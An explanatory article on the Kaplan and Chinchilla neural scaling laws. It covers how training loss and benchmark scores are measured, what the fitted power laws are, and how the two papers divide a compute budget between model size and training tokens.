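# What the Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws Predict: Training Loss versus Benchmark Performance

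## What are training loss and benchmark scores?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. The best-known ones for language models come from two papers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published a first set of formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their version is usually called Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test it.

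Both sets of formulas predict training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. People who use language models or worry about them mostly care about what the models can do, such as pass a medical exam or repair a broken program. Researchers measure those abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Bigger models tend to do better on both measures, so it is easy to mistake a prediction about loss for a prediction about benchmark scores.

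### Tokens and loss

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer." A common type of tokenizer keeps the ordinary words whole but splits the rarer "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den", so the sentence becomes seven tokens, including the full stop.

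Many tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the model card for a newer family of models, lists 201,088. In the text that Kaplan and colleagues collected, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word and 4.2 bytes per token. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text; a plain English letter takes one.)

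At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the model's parameters so that this token would get a higher probability. The cross-entropy loss, or just "loss", is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

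Suppose a model gives the next token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9 at three positions:

| Position | Probability of the actual next token | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Mean | | 0.728 |

The loss is about 0.73 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Some papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. The perplexity here is about 2.1, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

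A lower loss is better, and the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A correct token to which the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 nats to the sum, while one assigned 0.001 adds 6.9. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.8 nats for Kaplan and colleagues' tokenizer.

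Loss also has a floor above zero. No amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which word follows "My sister's name is". The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, written E. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text". Researchers cannot observe E directly, so they estimate it from how losses level off. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that the floor must be above zero, but saw no sign that their models were getting near it.

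The Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws predict pretraining loss, which is the loss at the end of a model's first training stage, on text the model has not already seen. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens as a test set. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used a smoothed version of the training loss. They could do so because their models trained on less than one full pass through the data, so each new batch was unseen text.

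### Why two losses may not be comparable

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Two models might assign the same probability to a passage, with a total negative log probability of 3,000 nats. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 3.0 nats per token. If the other's splits it into 800, its loss is 3.75, even though both models predict the passage equally well.

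The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, since the number of bytes belongs to the text and stays the same however anyone cuts it. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) puts the principle this way: the information in a test set does not depend on its segmentation. The conversion, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) writes it, is

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats ÷ ln 2)

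Both models in the example come out at 1.03 bits per byte.

Bits per byte gives models a common denominator, but the tokenizer still affects the score. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) reports bits per byte for untrained models that give every token the same probability. A neutral measure would score these models equally, but on English web text their scores differed, and a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the lowest score. They differed because byte-pair encoding turns common strings into single tokens, so the tokenizer contains some information about the language before the model is trained. Untrained models using two published 200,000-token tokenizers, built by different methods, differed by 0.88 bits per byte. This effect does not matter when comparing models that share a tokenizer, but it is a reason for care with small differences between models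 from different laboratories.

Bits per byte still depends on the choice of text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla on several collections, using the same tokenizer throughout, and got 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.667 on web pages and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, scored 0.691 on the web pages. Moving from web pages to code changed the number more than ten times as much as moving from Gopher to Chinchilla. A loss of 2.1 or 0.7 means little unless one knows which text it was measured on, and the same is true of the constants in a scaling law.

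### Parameters, tokens, computation and power laws

Scaling laws use three quantities as inputs:

- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in training.
- C is the training computation, in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

Papers count the parameters in N slightly differently. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. The difference is small for large models.

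C is approximately 6ND. When the model makes its prediction (the forward pass), each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which comes to 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards (the backward pass) takes about twice as many. The total is about 6N operations per token, multiplied by the D tokens used in training.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The formula leaves out some computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the input passage. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a detailed count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two differed by at most about 10%.

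In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. In the invented example in the middle column below, every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 0.89. The right-hand column includes an irreducible loss of 1.5 nats, and only the loss above this amount follows a power law, shrinking by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computation.

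| Computation (relative) | Loss, pure power law | Loss, power law plus a floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.59 | 1.92 |

The returns diminish quickly. In the pure power law, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.43 nats and the fourth lowers it by only 0.31, though the fourth increase is a thousand times larger. The middle column makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which tempts people to extend it. The two columns stay within 0.08 nats of each other over the first four steps but are 0.33 apart after eight, so a formula can fit the available models very well and still be wrong for much larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues fitted laws without a floor, while Hoffmann and colleagues included one.

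### How benchmarks produce a score

Unlike losses measured on the same text, benchmark scores do not share a unit. Most benchmarks use one of three scoring rules.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are often scored from the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, without the model writing any text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure: the tester feeds in the question, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of each possible answer, and counts the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. Accuracy is the share of questions where that choice is correct.

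The tester still has to decide how to present the options and score the answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo give the example of a question about which piece of safety equipment keeps mold spores out of the lungs. The tester can print the four options in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, or leave the options out and compare the probabilities of "safety goggles", "breathing mask" and so on. Long answers tend to score lower with the second method because every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so some testers divide it by the answer's length. Such details can change the score a great deal. On the same science questions, Biderman and colleagues got 50.1% from Mistral-7B with one common style of prompt and 72.4% with another.

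Exact match applies when the model writes its own answer, for instance to a math word problem. The tester extracts the final answer from the model's text, usually with a simple pattern-matching rule, and compares it with the reference. Answers get no partial credit, and a correct answer in an unexpected format may count as wrong.

For programming tasks, the tester runs the model's code against a set of tests and reports the pass rate, which is the share of problems where the code passes. Models generate text partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes, so pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate and pass@100 is a much looser standard.

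Every score has a chance level, which a model reaches by guessing, and a ceiling. MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, offers four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. Hoffmann and colleagues list MMLU scores of 34.5% for an average human rater, 60.0% for Gopher, 67.6% for Chinchilla and 89.8% for human experts. The ceiling is at most 100%, and lower if some reference answers are wrong. For exact match and pass rates, the chance level is usually close to zero, since a random string almost never solves an equation or runs as a program. Scores near either end are poor measures of ability, because two models at 25% on MMLU may differ in how much they know, and two models at the ceiling may differ in what they could do on harder questions.

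Schaeffer and Koyejo scored untrained models on MMLU's answer letters, varying only the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary, from 256 tokens to about a million. Bits per byte on the correct letters ranged from 4.34 to 10.00. Accuracy was 22.95% throughout, because these models always end up with the first option, which is correct in 22.95% of the questions. The definitions of loss and accuracy therefore allow loss to vary while accuracy stays the same. Because the case is artificial, it doesn't show how the two move together when real models learn.

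### Base models and post-trained models

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. The chatbots and agents that people use have also been post-trained. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the usual stages of post-training as fine-tuning on examples of good answers, tuning towards human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is somewhat blurred, and textbooks such as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) now also mention "mid-training" as a way of adapting a next-token predictor to useful tasks.

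Both scaling laws describe pretraining, but benchmark scores may come from base models, which have only been pretrained, or from models further trained to follow instructions. The two kinds are often tested by different methods. Biderman and colleagues note that comparing the probabilities a model assigns to given answers suits base models, which cannot be relied on to follow instructions, while scoring answers the model writes is closer to real use. Many commercial services hide the probabilities or restrict access to them, so outside testers can score only written answers.

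Post-training can raise a model's benchmark score without changing its pretraining loss, which is already fixed. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) takes a modest view of what post-training adds, citing evidence from 2025 that the common methods mostly make a useful answer more likely on the first attempt and do not fundamentally extend a model's reasoning. Even if that is all post-training does, two models with the same pretraining loss can have quite different pass@1 scores, because pass@1 measures success on the first attempt.

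Hoffmann and colleagues report both training losses and benchmark scores. They used fitted formulas to choose a size for Chinchilla that would give a low loss for the computation used to train it, but they learned its MMLU score, 67.6%, by running the test. They compared that score with predictions from 73 human forecasters, whose average prediction for the best score in June 2023 was 63.4%, which Chinchilla had already passed in 2022. Calculating such a score in advance would require a second relation, from loss to accuracy, which a scaling law for loss does not supply. A forecaster would have to establish whether a dependable relation of that kind exists, and for which benchmarks, before using a loss curve to predict future abilities.

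## What did Kaplan and colleagues find in 2020?

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls along smooth power laws as the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation increases, and that the finer details of the model's design matter much less. They used these curves to work out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more training text, and recommended using most of it for the bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues overturned this recommendation two years later.

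### The experiment

The team trained a large number of Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. They ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The training text, WebText2, came from web pages that Reddit users had shared in links with at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that someone had found them worth reading. The team trained some models on the full 23 billion tokens and others on subsets as small as 22 million.

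At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program adjusts the model's parameters once. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps with about 524,000 tokens per batch, a total of 131 billion tokens, or almost six passes through WebText2.

The team left embeddings out of N because including them made models with different numbers of layers seem to follow different curves. Without embeddings, the models followed a single curve, except those with only one layer or an extreme shape.

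### Three power laws

Each law describes the test loss when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. For the parameter law, the team trained models of many sizes on all of WebText2 until the models had nearly stopped improving. For the data law, they trained one fairly large model on subsets of different sizes and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. The computation law assumes the best model size for each budget and a batch size small enough to waste no computation.

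| Scarce resource | Predicted loss | Resource × 2 | Resource × 10 | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | loss × 0.95 | loss × 0.84 | about 9,000-fold |
| Tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | loss × 0.94 | loss × 0.80 | about 1,500-fold |
| Computation (C) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | loss × 0.97 | loss × 0.89 | about 1,000,000-fold |

C is in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The constants other than the exponents depend on the tokenizer, so only the exponents have much meaning outside this experiment.

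If a model has a loss of 3.00 nats and is limited by its number of parameters, doubling that number should reduce the loss to about 2.85. Ten times as much computation, used efficiently, should reduce the loss from 3.00 to 2.67, and another tenfold increase should reduce it to 2.38.

The fits covered a factor of about a million in parameters and a hundred million in computation, but only a few hundred in data. Power laws fit the points clearly better than alternatives such as a logarithm. The team excluded one-layer models and, for the parameter law, the largest models, which had not finished improving.

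*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper on OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, tested the law for computation two orders of magnitude beyond its original range and found at most a slight departure from it.

Because the exponents are small, there is some disagreement about whether the laws are good news. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that if accuracy means the reciprocal of the loss, the computation required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, and calls this "poor but predictable scaling". The arithmetic is right, but whether the scaling is poor depends on how much a given drop in loss is worth, which the exponents don't measure.

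### Parameters and data together

In practice both resources are limited. Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws in one formula:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c / N)^(α_N / α_D) + D_c / D ]^α_D

The equation reduces to the parameter law when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the data law when model size is unlimited, because the first term does. The team chose this form partly for those two properties and partly on the more speculative argument that overfitting should shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is large. A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training text that do not carry over to new text. Fitting all four constants at once gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³, close to the values from the separate fits.

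With those constants, the formula gives these losses for two model sizes:

| Training tokens | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters | Gain from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 3.28 | 3.22 | 0.06 |
| 2.2 billion | 2.86 | 2.62 | 0.24 |
| 22 billion | 2.77 | 2.37 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 2.76 | 2.32 | 0.44 |

On a small dataset, making a model ten times larger barely improves it. The team estimated that D must be at least 5,000 × N^0.74 to keep overfitting negligible, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the data. Their formula for loss fitted well except on the smallest subset, where one pass through the text took only 40 training steps.

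This rule is for avoiding overfitting when a model can train on the same data any number of times. Kaplan and colleagues calculated separately how to reach a given loss with the least compute.

### How to divide a budget of computation

Since C is about 6ND, a bigger model has to train on less text at a fixed budget. To find the best compromise, the team needed to know how loss falls during training. They fitted the learning curves with

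L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

where S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if it trained until it stopped improving. The second is the extra loss from stopping after S steps.

The adjustment for batch size relies on *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018). Each training step uses a batch of text to estimate which way to move the parameters. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, so doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of steps required. Once a batch is very large, the estimate is almost exact and further doubling wastes computation. At the critical batch size, which lies between these extremes, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples.

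Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size and found that it depended on the loss a model had reached, not on the model's size. The critical batch size roughly doubled each time the loss fell by 13%, and reached one to two million tokens for their largest models.

The allocation follows from these two fits:

1. One percent more parameters lowers the first term of the learning-curve formula by about 0.077%. One percent more steps lowers the second term by about 0.76%. At a fixed budget, the best split is where the two gains are equal in nats, which happens when the second term is about a tenth of the first. Training should therefore stop when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model could eventually reach.
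2. As models grow, the second term has to shrink in step with the first to stay at a tenth of it. The first shrinks slowly with N and the second quickly with S, so a tenfold larger model needs only about a quarter more steps.
3. The larger model also reaches a lower loss, which raises the critical batch size by a factor of about 2.3. A quarter more steps with batches 2.3 times as large makes about three times as much data.
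4. Ten times the parameters and three times the data cost thirty times the computation. N therefore grows roughly as C^0.7.

The paper's own calculation from its formulas has the best model size growing with compute (C) as C^0.71. Reading the best model size for each compute budget directly off the training runs gives an exponent of 0.73, the figure people usually quote. The amount of training data then grows as C^0.27, almost entirely through larger batches (C^0.24), while the number of steps barely increases (C^0.03).

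Under this rule, ten times as much compute should go to a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. The fitted constants give about 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens for one petaflop/s-day, and about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens for 1,000 petaflop/s-days. The ratio falls from about 15 tokens per parameter to less than one.

A model stopped early would still improve with more training, but the same computation is better used on a larger model, which learns more from each token. The team compared their rule with training to within 2% of the final loss, which they took to be the usual practice. Reaching the same loss under their rule takes 2.7 times the parameters but 65% less computation. Models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size need at most 20% more computation, so the exact size is not critical.

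GPT-3's developers applied the rule, writing that they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They trained the largest, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) seemed to add support in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, where they also found exponents near 0.7 for images, video and mathematics problems. But that paper shares several authors and much of its method with Kaplan and colleagues' original paper, so an error in the method could have produced the same exponent in both.

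Later work on the critical batch size supports part of the derivation. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data and hardly at all with model size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it at many points during the training of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The two curves were similar, but both rose quickly and then levelled off. Merrill and colleagues also found that the gradient noise scale, a shortcut for estimating the critical batch size, was too low by several orders of magnitude. This does not affect the allocation rule, because Kaplan and colleagues used direct measurements for it. But they said they were "not especially confident" in their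 batch-size formula outside the range they had tested. This is a significant weakness, because larger batches account for nearly all the growth in data under their rule.

### The shape of the model

A Transformer with a given number of parameters can have many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of layers, the width and other internal proportions while keeping the parameter count fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. For example, a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 reached a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600.

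A 3% difference in loss is small beside the effect of a millionfold change in N. But the parameter law predicts the same gain from about 50% more parameters, so a developer paying for a large training run would not ignore it. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, reach a similar view from a fit to the Chinchilla models. They estimate that the best ratio of width to depth is about 64, and that any ratio between 20 and 180 raises the reducible part of the loss by less than 5%. They conclude that shape can affect loss, but that most developers already use ratios close enough to the optimum for it to make little difference.

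The result applies to the proportions of a Transformer, not to other kinds of network. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where good predictions depend on using more of the earlier text.

### Loss on other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the gains from larger models carried over to other kinds of text. They took models trained only on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and measured their loss on English Wikipedia, two collections of books and Common Crawl (a broad scrape of the web). The losses differed somewhat from the loss on WebText2, but they fell almost in parallel with it as models grew, and the gap widened only very slowly.

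A model's loss on the other texts depended almost entirely on its loss on WebText2. If a small model at the end of its training and a large one partway through had equal losses on WebText2, they had about equal losses on the books too. The number of layers made no difference.

This experiment relates one loss to another, and the parallel curves show that better prediction on one kind of prose carries over to another. Kaplan and colleagues did not give these models exams or programming problems, so the curves don't show how better prediction affects benchmark scores, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that scaling laws predict general ability.

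Even the relationship between losses is less regular at larger scale. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, loss on several test collections followed a power law for models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters, clearly deviated from that power law. Its loss was close to the trend on a collection of books but far from it on a set of summaries. The paper suggests that either Gopher had too little training or the power law stops holding at that size.

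### Where the laws have to break

Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from a power law in their results, but they knew that one had to occur eventually, because a pure power law predicts that loss will approach zero, which is impossible on real text.

They also found that their laws contradict each other well before that. Under the allocation rule, data grows only as about C^0.27, so by the data law the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03. The law for computation predicts a faster fall, as C^−0.05. Beyond some budget, it therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text.

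Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the crossing would occur at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that a Transformer might have learned everything reliable that text contains by that point, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

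The crossing was several orders of magnitude beyond their experiments, but training runs soon came within its stated margin of error. By the 6ND formula, GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days later that year, and Chinchilla used about 6,800 in 2022.

Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in image models and suggested how it might be resolved. A large model learns more from each token than a small one, so increasing model size is a good use of compute. But any model can learn only so much from a token. Once models learn most of it on the first pass, making them larger helps little, and further progress requires more data. They thought the best balance between parameters and data might then change. The 2022 revision did shift the balance towards data, but for models of every size, not only those near the crossing. Part of the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results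 comes from how the two teams counted parameters, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) discusses.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. They had no theory to explain the laws, and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust the laws. They had tuned the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, but had not tried higher rates for short runs. This matters because their allocation rule recommends short runs.

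Finally, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to find out whether lower loss leads to better performance on language tasks. They warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, just as an economy can grow steadily for decades without the totals showing which technologies are behind the growth. In the GPT-3 paper, an early test of the link between loss and performance, lower loss went along with better results on a wide range of tasks, but even the largest model did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

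## What did Hoffmann and colleagues change in 2022?

Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to use a larger computing budget is to increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate, so a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues had favoured bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a new formula for the loss.

At the time, most developers of large models were increasing N while keeping D roughly constant. GPT-3, Gopher, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, but all four were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

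### The training runs

The team trained more than 400 Transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million. The text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles, which it had also used to train Gopher.

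Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and in these runs it fell to a tenth of its peak. A model does best if the learning rate reaches its lowest point about when training ends. When the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run, the final loss was clearly worse. Measuring how well a model does with 20 billion tokens therefore requires a schedule made for 20 billion tokens, because the model's loss at that point in a longer run will be too high. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, which partly explains why their answer differed.

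### Three ways to find the best model size

In one method, the team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters and compared their training curves. They trained each size four times, on schedules of different lengths, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 compute budgets, they found the run with the lowest loss and took its size and token count as the best available for that budget. They then fitted power laws to the results, and the best N and the best D both grew as C^0.50.

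The IsoFLOP method (the name means "equal floating-point operations") compares only finished runs. The team chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and for each one trained models of many sizes, giving each model just enough text to use up the budget. With 10²¹ operations, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters gets about 170 billion tokens and one with 10 billion gets about 17 billion. Plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, because loss rises when models are too small or are trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve, with model size on a logarithmic scale, and took its lowest point as the best size. A line through the nine lowest points gave model size N growing as C^0.49 and training tokens D as C^0.51.

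The IsoFLOP method became popular because it needs only simple curve fitting, but the valleys are not exact parabolas. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to noise-free losses generated from the Chinchilla formula. It recovered the right exponents but misestimated the best model size by up to a few percent. The errors can be larger on real data. When they applied the method to published runs for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, it overestimated the best number of tokens for the largest model by about 60%, compared with fitting a full formula. Most of this error came from budgets where the runs lay to one side of the valley or barely showed one. The error would waste only an estimated 6.5% of the computation, because the valleys are shallow near the bottom.

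The parametric method fits a formula for L(N, D) to the final losses from both sets of runs and calculates the best split from it. This gave N growing as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54. The last column below shows each method's result for 5.76 × 10²³ operations, which Hoffmann and colleagues took as Gopher's budget.

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Effect of ten times the computation | Best split for Gopher's budget |
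|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | N × 3.2, D × 3.2 | 67 billion parameters, 1.5 trillion tokens |
| IsoFLOP | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | N × 3.1, D × 3.2 | 63 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Parametric fit | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | N × 2.9, D × 3.5 | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens |

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for N, 0.73, is far above the uncertainty range of 0.46 to 0.53 that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for their IsoFLOP estimate.

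The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share the same text, tokenizer and type of model, and the parametric fit reuses the runs from the other two. The team did repeat the IsoFLOP analysis on two parts of MassiveText, and found an exponent for N of 0.50 on C4 (cleaned web pages) and 0.53 on code.

### The formula for the loss

The parametric method uses this formula:

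L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss that a model with N parameters would have even after perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Doubling the number of parameters cuts the parameter term by 21%, and doubling the number of tokens cuts the data term by 18%. The exponents α and β are not comparable to the much smaller 0.076 and 0.095 in Kaplan and colleagues' laws, because those describe the whole loss, while α and β describe only the part above the floor. Theoretical results for simpler cases suggest exponents of about one half, so both terms shrink more slowly than that theory would allow.

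The best split of a budget follows from the formula in two steps. When C is fixed, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the parameter term by about α percent, and the missing tokens raise the data term by about β percent. At the best split, these two changes cancel out:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

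The exponent for N depends only on α and β. If they were equal, parameters and tokens would grow at the same rate. Because β is slightly smaller, extra text reduces its term more slowly than extra parameters reduce theirs, so the best split shifts gradually towards more text as compute grows.

The result is sensitive to rounding. For Gopher's compute budget, the rounded constants above give 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, report the unrounded exponents (0.3392 and 0.2849) from the source files of the Hoffmann paper. These exponents give the 40 billion parameters in the table.

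The formula also predicts how the lowest achievable loss falls with computation. At the best split, both terms shrink as C^−0.15, so ten times the computation removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. Starting from Gopher's budget, the first tenfold increase would lower the loss from 1.93 to 1.86 nats, and the next to 1.81.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

All three methods implied that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. The estimates of the best size ranged from about 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of that range for Chinchilla.

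With the published constants, Gopher's parameter term is 406.4 / (2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34, or 0.052 nats. Its data term is 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28, or 0.251 nats. The table gives the same calculation for Chinchilla and three other cases.

| Model | N | D | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
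| The formula's best split for Gopher's budget | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.109 | 0.132 | 1.93 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 768 billion | 0.042 | 0.193 | 1.92 |
| Suggested alternative to PaLM | 140 billion | 3 trillion | 0.066 | 0.132 | 1.89 |

Chinchilla's parameter term is 0.031 nats higher than Gopher's because the model is smaller, and its data term is 0.088 nats lower because it trained on more text. The net reduction is about 0.06 nats, or 19% of Gopher's loss above the floor. Gopher's developers would have done better to use less of their compute on parameters and more on data, since one percent more tokens would have lowered Gopher's loss four times as much as one percent more parameters.

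By the 6ND formula, Chinchilla used about 17% more computation than Gopher, though Hoffmann and colleagues treat the budgets as equal. This makes little difference to the comparison, because Chinchilla's predicted loss is still 1.94 if its training data is reduced to 1.2 trillion tokens to match Gopher's budget.

The formula implies that even Chinchilla was too large, but the best split would lower its loss by less than 0.01 nats. Whether the best size is 40 billion or 67 billion parameters therefore matters little for the loss at this budget, though it matters more for the cost of running the model and the amount of text a developer has to collect.

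PaLM, a Google model that came out shortly after Chinchilla, used about four times as much computation by the 6ND formula. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) predicted that PaLM would beat Chinchilla if both trained on the same text, even though PaLM divided its computation inefficiently between parameters and training tokens. They estimated that 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would have been a better use of PaLM's budget. A model with an inefficient split can thus have a lower loss than one with an efficient split if its budget is large enough.

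As the formula would suggest, Chinchilla had a lower measured loss than Gopher, in bits per byte, on all 19 collections in the Pile, a public set of varied texts. The reductions ranged from about 3% to 16%, with a median of 4%, compared with the 3% reduction the formula predicts on MassiveText. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might contain more of the test passages, which would inflate its results.

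Chinchilla's training also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and stored a more precise copy of the parameters. In a test on models with 680 million parameters, these changes lowered the loss by themselves, so the new split cannot account for all of Chinchilla's lead.

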